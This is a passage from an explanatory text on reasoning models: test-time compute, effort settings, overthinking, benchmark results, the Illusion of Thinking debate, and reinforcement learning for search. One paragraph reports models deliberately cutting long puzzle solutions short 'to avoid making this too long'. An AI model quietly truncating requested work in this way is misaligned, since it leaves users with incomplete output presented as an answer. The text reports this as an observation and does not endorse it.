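| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If a model has a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, choosing one of five attempts at random gives the right answer 40% of the time. Voting among the same five attempts gives the right answer 32% of the time, and a perfect selector gives it 92% of the time.

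OpenAI got o1's best AIME result by generating 1,000 attempts at each problem and ranking them with a selector. OpenAI called it a "learned scoring function", presumably a network trained to predict whether a solution is correct. The top-ranked answers were right for 93% of the problems, or 13.9 out of 15 on average, so o1 found the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts for at least 93% of the problems. The comparison with voting isn't quite fair, since the vote used only 64 attempts. But more votes wouldn't have helped on problems where o1's most common answer was wrong.

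These methods take a lot of computation. Voting used 64 times as many attempts to raise accuracy by 9 points, and ranking used 1,000 times as many to raise it by 19. Each gained roughly five or six points per tenfold increase in attempts.

OpenAI ran a cleaner test of selection at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It entered a version of o1 with further training in programming, under the same rules as the human contestants, who had ten hours to solve six problems and could make at most 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem, then chose which to submit using the contest's public test cases, additional tests written by a model, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI estimates that choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored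 156 points on average.

When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, without the system selecting which programs to submit. In effect, the contest's grader did the selecting, since bad submissions carried no penalty. The model could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system couldn't reliably identify them.

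A scorer that is usually right can still fail to pick out a correct solution when correct attempts are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a scorer accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 10 are correct, and the scorer accepts 9 of those along with about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. Picking at random from the accepted solutions gives a correct one about 15% of the time. That is much better than 1%, but far below the chance that at least one of the 1,000 attempts is correct, which is over 99.99%. Selection therefore works best where checking is easy and nearly certain, as it is for programs with thorough tests.

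Companies still use parallel attempts for difficult tests. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* describes how Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its two-hour engineering exam for job candidates. With "parallel test-time compute" and up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, the model outperformed everyone who had taken the exam. A user who asks the same model a question in the ordinary way may get a weaker answer.

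### Who decides how long to think

Developers usually control the length of a single chain through the reasoning effort setting. Anthropic's software writes the chosen level into the prompt, so the model reads it along with the request. Anthropic describes the setting as soft guidance that influences how often and how deeply Claude thinks but doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. A plain instruction can have a similar effect. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage thinking, although asking the model to think less doesn't reliably reduce it on Claude Haiku 5.5.

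A developer can also set a hard limit on the total output, including both the thinking and the visible reply. A model that thinks for too long may be cut off before it finishes answering, and the developer still pays for the thinking. Anthropic recommends raising the limit if the question needed that much reasoning and lowering the effort if it didn't.

These settings leave the choice to someone who may not know how hard the question is. With GPT-5, OpenAI tried to automate this choice in ChatGPT using a router, a program that sent each request to either the fast model or the reasoning model. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the router's choice was based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on which answers users preferred, when they switched models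 themselves, and how often the answers were correct.

A router has to estimate how difficult a question is before any model has worked on it, and the wording can be a poor guide. "Is 1,000,001 a prime number?" looks as simple as a question about a capital city, but finding that the number is 101 × 9,901 takes some searching. The user may get a confident guess if the router sends this question to the fast model, but sending every short question to the reasoning model would make most users wait for no benefit.

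GPT-5's launch went badly, and many critics blamed the router. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, when it was a collection of stronger and weaker ones. OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". The Decoder reported that OpenAI also raised the limit on "Thinking" to 3,000 messages a week, and that ChatGPT switched to a smaller reasoning model once users reached that limit.

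The router increased the use of reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used reasoning had risen from less than 1% to 7%, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing WIRED. But the extra reasoning was expensive, and many users disliked the wait. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped automatic routing for its free and cheapest paid plans.

Adaptive thinking lets the model decide whether and how long to think. In one conversation, Claude may answer a simple factual question immediately and think at length about a difficult bug. When it uses tools, it can think again after each result, so it can respond to difficulties that were not apparent from the original question. Anthropic notes that Claude usually does most of its thinking right after a new message from the user, and may do none in follow-up steps, even at the highest effort. The effort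 setting still affects how readily the model starts thinking.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that is longer than a question requires. Often the extra reasoning only wastes tokens. When accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer, they call it inverse scaling.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which this happens. One of their tasks begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the opening statement and the question, they inserted up to five irrelevant statements, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code that suggested a more complicated way to count. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind of distraction.

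The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" experiments, they asked the model to do more or less thinking, for example by giving it a budget of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. In the "natural" experiments, they set no budget. They collected five responses to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest responses with that of the longest.

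With the mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right when it did little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With the Python distractions, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled experiments. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 barely changed with reasoning length in the controlled experiments on mathematical distractions, and it improved with longer reasoning on the Python ones.

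The largest drop was in DeepSeek's R1. With five mathematical distractions, its accuracy was 70% for its shortest responses and 30% for its longest. But Gema and colleagues saw this decline only in the natural experiments, not when they asked R1 for more thinking. In the natural experiments, R1 may have written more because it was already failing to solve the problem, in which case cutting it short wouldn't have produced the right answer. Opus 4's decline is better evidence that long reasoning can itself cause mistakes, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers raised the budget.

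Zebra puzzles, which are larger versions of the puzzle about Alice, Bob and Carol, show the same difference. Several models, including Opus 4, solved more of them with a larger thinking budget. But when response length varied naturally, longer responses tended to be less accurate. Someone who saw only the natural responses might wrongly conclude that all these models should think less.

The reasoning on the counting task suggests that the mistakes arise when models use all the information in the prompt. Their reasoning first followed the irrelevant details, then considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. Using all the information makes sense in competition mathematics, where almost every number in a problem matters, and training on such problems may have reinforced the habit.

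Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In another version, Gema and colleagues phrased the trivial question like a famous paradox. Unexpectedly, o3 was more accurate when the prompt contained more distractions. Their explanation is that o3 associated the familiar form with a hard problem, and that the extra material made the form harder to recognise.

In another test, models predicted students' grades from data that included misleading features. With longer reasoning, some models stopped relying on sensible assumptions and relied instead on features that seemed plausible but didn't predict the grades. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

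Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and all of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. On ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, the models remained accurate as their reasoning got longer. The results show that more thinking can do harm, but not how often it does so in everyday use. Irrelevant material is common there, though, since people paste in long documents and search tools return pages that are only loosely related.

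Further training can reduce the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that process sound. The base model had no training in reasoning, and its accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. After standard reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated with no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, which the model reached with only 35–40 tokens of reasoning.

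### Tokens, delay and price in late 2026

*GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives the model's scores at five effort levels on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and factual knowledge. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins |
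| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

The gains shrink faster than they would on a logarithmic curve. Each doubling of tokens adds about 11 points between low and medium effort, about 6 between medium and high, and less than 2 between high and max. Xhigh uses 26% more tokens than high, and the user waits more than twice as long for the same score. Part of the reason may be that the index includes factual recall questions, where more thinking can't supply a missing fact.

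The model generates 45–49 tokens a second at every effort level, so the longer delay comes almost entirely from the additional thinking. In 200 seconds, at 45 tokens a second, it can generate about 9,000 tokens. These would cost about 45 cents at $50 per million output tokens, compared with less than a cent at low effort. The times per task are much longer because many of the tests take several steps, with new thinking at each one.

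According to its pricing notes, OpenAI charges the same rate per token at every reasoning level in its ChatGPT work and coding tools, unless otherwise noted, so higher effort costs more because it uses more tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, the average cost of an index task rose from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max, according to Artificial Analysis. Max effort used 5.3 times as many output tokens but cost only 4.4 times as much, probably because part of the cost is for reading the input. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-6.1 Terra to start at medium effort and go higher only if the improvement is worth the time and tokens.

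Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort scored highest, with 65 points, and was the most expensive of the 73 models in the comparison. Its average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It scored eight points more than GPT-6 Astra at max effort, but cost over four times as much and took more than twice as long.

Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, used eleven times as many tokens at max effort as at low effort, and its score rose from 58 to 66 on an older version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Going from xhigh to max added the last of those points and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. Few everyday requests would justify that increase, but it might be a bargain for a task where one mistake would waste hours of work.

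Customers can also pay to shorten the wait. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price per token. At best, this would cut Fable 5.2's typical wait before an answer from 232 seconds to about 93. Unlike the steps in a longer chain, parallel attempts can run at the same time, so 64 attempts take about as long as the slowest one, but the customer pays for all 64.

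Newer models have lowered the cost of a given score much faster than users could by adjusting the effort setting. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's 57 points at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cost per task fell from $6.24 to roughly 94 cents in less than three months.

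## How much more accurate reasoning models are

When OpenAI launched o1, it compared the model with GPT-4o on a range of tests, scoring one attempt per question. The last column below shows how much o1 reduced the error rate.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Reduction in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 77.3% | 54% |
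| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 29% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 23% |

(The text of the launch post puts GPT-4o's AIME score at 12%, while its appendix gives 9.3%. The gap to o1 is enormous either way.)

o1 improved most on problems that take several steps of calculation. Physics questions often do, whereas more of the biology questions may depend on knowing a particular fact. The biology result is shaky, though. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and only about 19 of them are in biology, so a gain of 7.6 points amounts to one or two questions.

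GPT-4o already answered 88% of MMLU questions correctly, so no model could beat it by more than 12 points. o1 outscored GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects. But o1-preview scored 92.3%, higher than the finished o1, so a difference of a point or two on this test probably means little.

Reasoning models improved on chat models about as much in programming as in mathematics. In simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o earned a rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors, and o1 earned 1,673, better than 89%. By the usual formula for such ratings, o1's 865-point lead means it should beat GPT-4o more than 99% of the time.

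OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 outscored them. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in every respect, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

Higher accuracy on exams doesn't guarantee better answers to open-ended requests. In OpenAI's blind comparison, raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. Its training may explain this, since an automatic check can reward a correct number but not a well-written letter. The comparison also measured preference, not accuracy, so raters could have favored an answer that was persuasive but wrong.

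OpenAI reported that external experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and did especially well in programming, business and consulting, and coming up with ideas. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the drop could be from 50 major errors per hundred tasks to 40, or from 5 to 4. Users would have to check o3's work far more carefully if it made 40 errors per hundred tasks than if it made 4.

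All of these comparisons vary the model as well as the amount of thinking. OpenAI hasn't said whether o1 started from the same pretrained network as GPT-4o, so some of the gap could come from better pretraining.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

A hybrid model can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same network. The difference is large in mathematics. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 63% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 24% with it off.

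The 39-point gap probably understates the value of written reasoning, because Qwen3-8B had apparently learned in training to reason in its visible answer too. With thinking off, it wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 11,394 with thinking on and 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model of similar size. Qwen3-8B's responses with thinking off also contained the word "wait" 646 times.

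Thinking also helps models judge other models' answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judging with and without thinking. In the reasoning category, both modes were right on 79.9% of the examples, only the thinking mode was right on 16.6%, and only the non-thinking mode was right on 1.7%. The thinking mode was therefore 96.4% accurate, and the non-thinking mode 81.6%. In the ordinary chat category, both modes were right on 93.4%, which left little room for thinking to improve accuracy.

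The gains are smaller but still substantial in a specialised scientific task. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) had models sort astronomical observations into five classes, with 1,500 observations per run. Thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 percentage points. Among the models that benefited, the more capable ones gained more.

A model can't calculate what a particular person will say in a survey, because it has incomplete information about that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested three models and found that thinking changed their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, while making each prediction 3 to 21 times slower. However, when the models had the most information about each respondent, thinking improved the correlation between their predictions and people's actual answers, in the best case from 0.50 to 0.59.

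Thinking can even reduce accuracy on simple operations with individual characters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma4-31B performed essentially the same with thinking on or off on four tasks it could already do almost perfectly. *SyntaxBench* suggests that when a model can already do the task, a long chain of thought introduces variations in format that do more harm than good.

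A more worrying weakness for professional work is that models can reason at length from a figure without checking whether it makes sense. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how strongly different sources influenced three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Sources that described a specious method had almost no influence, but sources with specious numbers influenced the models about as much as sources with a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off.

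### Questions the models may have seen

A high score can reflect memorization if the test questions, or close copies, were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for signs of it in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) before turning to puzzles. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the chat model built on the same base network.

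In one comparison, each thinking model and its non-thinking counterpart got the same total number of tokens. Since answers without thinking are shorter, the non-thinking models got more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The thinking models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025.

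This measure favours the non-thinking models, because a user with twenty different answers usually can't tell which is right. The gap may have grown because newer problems need more reasoning, but human competitors scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier. The models scored lower in 2025, possibly because some of the 2024 problems had leaked into their training data.

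Contamination (test questions leaking into the training data) inflates all the scores, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. A model that remembers an answer can give it without reasoning, so leaked questions should narrow the gap between scores with and without reasoning.

A more direct check is to write a new test after training ends. OpenAI did this for software security, where the training data for earlier versions of its models could have included information about the flaws in the test. On ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a version built from flaws found between June and August 2026, OpenAI reports scores of 39.0% and 5.5% respectively, so Astra's lead did not depend on old questions. The new flaws may have been harder to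 exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop in scores.

Models can also rely too much on the form of a question. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles with and without a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the trick riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the others, because it usually looked for a trick anyway. GPT-5.4 fell from 91.1% to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1, a chat model, from 93.5% to 46.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%, so the habit is avoidable.

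### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's researchers wanted problems whose difficulty they could control and whose solutions they could check step by step, so they chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023. The other three puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

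The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers collected 25 responses for each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking models matched or beat the thinking ones while using fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models were more accurate. Beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle and model, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

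Two other findings made the collapse look like a deep limitation. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model used fewer reasoning tokens, although it had plenty left. The models also failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the exact procedure to follow.

Sceptics welcomed the paper. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated it as further evidence that even the newest reasoning models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

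Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the river puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so the models had received zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were right, though the test had few trials.

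The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Apple's revised paper limits its river puzzles to fewer than six pairs. The objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to solve the 12-disk puzzle, but the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that on the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that had merely stopped early would have produced a correct but incomplete list.

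Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about length directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, continuing from where it had left off, so no single response had to be long. It still struggled at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

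On the river puzzles, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a four-person boat once the researchers left out the impossible puzzles. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, apparently including the three-pair puzzle that Apple cites as evidence of early collapse, so that failure seems specific to the models Apple tested.

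### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

A model can know how to solve a puzzle and still make a mistake in a long solution. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The table shows what this means for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
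| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would appear to collapse at about 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same idea as the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to one half:

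H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes H about ten times as large.

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" measures execution separately from planning by using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. The model receives a list of these words and must look up their numbers and keep a running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single response. R1 completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 with thinking more than 2,100.

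The experiment also showed one reason errors can accumulate faster than the formula predicts. The researchers gave non-thinking models a false record of their own earlier answers, with a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but thinking models did not. This may be another reason, besides the extra computation, that reasoning helps with long tasks.

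Execution errors explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result, but not all of Apple's findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake on the 12-disk puzzle before move 50, yet got through more than 100 moves of the 10-disk puzzle. A constant error rate wouldn't produce that pattern. Nor would a low error rate explain why the model went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move river-crossing puzzle, since 99% accuracy per move would give it about a 90% chance of finishing. The model evidently had trouble finding a plan for that puzzle.

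Later models solve harder puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, and both were reliable on the river puzzles at every difficulty level. But only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and no model solved the fifth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models from Apple's study, was again much less reliable.

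Utsho and colleagues interpret sudden collapse as a sign that models match patterns, because they expect genuine reasoning to deteriorate gradually. But the pᵗ formula in their own paper predicts a steep fall even when the error rate is small and constant. The required format may also have affected some of their results. Nearly every model failed even the easiest Sudoku puzzles, and the researchers automatically failed any answer that didn't follow the prescribed layout. The evidence better supports the conclusion that reasoning lets models complete longer tasks, up to a limit that depends heavily on the model and the puzzle.

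### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

Recent models have almost no room left to improve on the tests that first showed o1's advantage. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, and the other five recent models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about seven questions.

Scores on much harder tests are also nearing the maximum. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems in advanced mathematics, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning models fail whenever a problem is new to them.

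New mathematical results are the best evidence that a model is not relying on memorised answers, because nobody had published the solutions. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that distance to 240, and Astra then helped prove that 186 is enough. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs, along with a shortened chain of thought and material for verifying them.

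Scores on tests modelled on professional work are lower and more uneven. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with the previous OpenAI model, using each model's best score at any reasoning effort.

| Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Workplace automation (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Data science (OpenAI's own tasks) | 30.5% | 40.9% |
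| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Health (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Medicinal chemistry (OpenAI's own tasks) | 47.4% | 49.3% |

These percentages can't be compared across rows because some tests give partial credit and others don't. Within rows, though, they show that a model can improve hugely in scientific computing and hardly at all in medicine. For law, OpenAI offers only an endorsement from a customer, Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who praises Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions but gives no error rate. None of these comparisons includes a model with reasoning switched off, so they can't show how much of a model's medical or legal skill depends on reasoning.

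OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and chose which to publish, though it included some in which Astra scored below another model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

Reasoning can account for most of the improvement in competition mathematics in 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning on a fixed pretrained network, almost as much as o1's 65-point lead over GPT-4o. o1 may also have had a better starting network, but R1-Zero's gain shows that a gap of about that size is possible without one.

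Nobody outside the companies can make the same calculation for the models of late 2026. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Raising the model's effort from low to max added 14 points on Artificial Analysis' index, but that is only part of the effect of reasoning, because the model already reasons at low effort. OpenAI also reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and changes to the network's design could all have contributed to this reduction.

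It may not be possible to divide the gains precisely between pretraining and reasoning, because better pretraining makes reasoning more productive. Suppose that better pretraining raises a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9%. If the model answers directly, and the question takes four steps that it doesn't write out, its success rate rises only from 96% to 99.6%. If it can write out a solution of 500 steps, its success rate rises from 0.7% to 61%. The model needs reasoning to attempt the long solution, but it would almost never complete it correctly without the better pretraining.

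## How search and code work inside the reasoning

Thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as last month's unemployment figure. In the search chatbots of 2023, software typically sent the user's question to a search engine, pasted the top results into the prompt and had the model write an answer from them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

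The weakness of RAG is that the search comes before any reasoning about the results. For example, searching for "Who was prime minister of Denmark when the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born?" mostly brings up pages about the opera house, few of which discuss Danish politics. Answering the question takes one search to find the architect (Jørn Utzon, born in April 1918) and then a second to find the prime minister at that date (Carl Theodor Zahle).

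o3 can do this because its searches happen during the chain of thought. It reads the results, judges whether they answer the question, and searches again if they don't. Willison noticed the difference within days of o3's launch.

### One question through the loop

Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature from February 2025, runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI optimised for browsing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives an example of a question that calls for both search and code: how much rain fell on average in July 2023 across California, Oregon and Washington, taken collectively? A model might handle it as follows. (The rainfall figures are invented.)

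1. The model plans. It needs the July 2023 rainfall for each state. "Collectively" suggests an average over the combined area, so it also needs the size of each state.
2. It writes a query such as "July rainfall California Oregon Washington", and the application returns a list of pages.
3. It opens the top page and sees that the figures are for a typical July, not for July 2023.
4. It adds the year and the name of the federal agency that keeps climate records to its query. This time it finds 0.1 inches for California, 0.2 for Oregon and 0.4 for Washington.
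5. It looks up the land areas, roughly 156,000, 96,000 and 66,000 square miles, and writes a short Python program to weight the rainfall by area. The result is 0.19 inches. A plain average of the three states would have been 0.23.
6. It answers 0.19 inches, explains the weighting and links to the pages it used.

A system that fetched pages only once might have reported the typical July figures from step 3. The Python tool in Deep Research has no internet access, so the model has to copy the numbers from the pages into its program, which adds another chance of error.

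Real searches are messier. In OpenAI's *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025), the Portuguese edition of the launch post, Deep Research looks for a 2012 conference paper in the journal *Scientific Reports*. It has to identify the "nano-compound" the paper studied, and the main clue is that the paper does not mention plasmons (waves of electrons in a metal).

The model's early results included a paper on plasmonic crystals, a topic the question excluded, but the paper's label as conference proceedings gave the model a lead. When it had trouble with a page, it considered looking for a saved copy. It then linked the papers to the 2012 spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society and looked for a list of the meeting's papers. After 19 searches and page visits, it was still eliminating candidates. OpenAI hid the rest to protect the answer. The visible steps are summaries of Deep Research's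 chain of thought, written by a second model.

### How reinforcement learning teaches a model when to search

Telling a model to search whenever it needs to gives unreliable results. According to the survey *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), models often benefit from explicit training in when and how to use a search engine. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to reason about when and how to use tools. Its announcement doesn't describe the rewards, but *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an open recipe for this kind of training.

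Search-R1 extends the method behind R1-Zero to search. A short template has the model reason between one pair of markers, write any search query between a second pair and give its answer between a third. When the model finishes a query, the software pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues until it answers or reaches the action limit. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

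The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. The model gets no extra reward for searching, writing a good query or finding the right page. It can still learn when to search, because attempts that search do better on some questions than attempts that don't.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question about an obscure actor. Four attempts search, and three of them are right. The other four answer from memory, and one is right. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for the attempts that searched and −0.5 for the others, so the update makes searching more probable on questions like this one. On a question about the capital of France, all eight attempts are right with or without a search, so every advantage is zero and the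 question doesn't change how often the model searches.

The same reward improves the queries, since a vague query tends to bring back useless passages and lead to a wrong answer. But it doesn't discourage unnecessary searches, because they don't lower the reward. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model's responses got shorter for the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler words, then longer as it searched more often. A developer who wanted fewer searches could subtract a little from the reward for each search.

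Search creates a complication that ordinary reasoning doesn't have, which is that the model didn't write all of the text in an attempt. Training normally makes every token of a successful attempt more probable. Applied to the retrieved passages, this would train the model to produce whatever Wikipedia paragraphs happened to be in front of it when it got an answer right. Jin and colleagues therefore leave those passages out of the update, a technique called masking. Leaving aside the clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the training increases

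Σ I(t) × ratio(t) × A(t) / Σ I(t)

Here ratio(t) measures how much more probable the update makes token t, and A(t) is the advantage. I(t) is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. If the model wrote 200 tokens and the search engine supplied 900, only the 200 count. The model still reads the search results, so they influence what it writes next.

Masking raised average accuracy on seven question-answering tests from 34.3% to 43.1%. *SSRL* (2025) found that masking also helped when a model wrote its own "search results" from memory, so the benefit doesn't come only from excluding text the model didn't write.

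The table compares several ways of using Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the same seven tests.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 18.1% |
| Search repeatedly, by prompting alone (Search-o1) | 20.6% |
| Search repeatedly, by prompting alone (IRCoT) | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Search once, then answer (RAG) | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Search-R1) | 43.1% |

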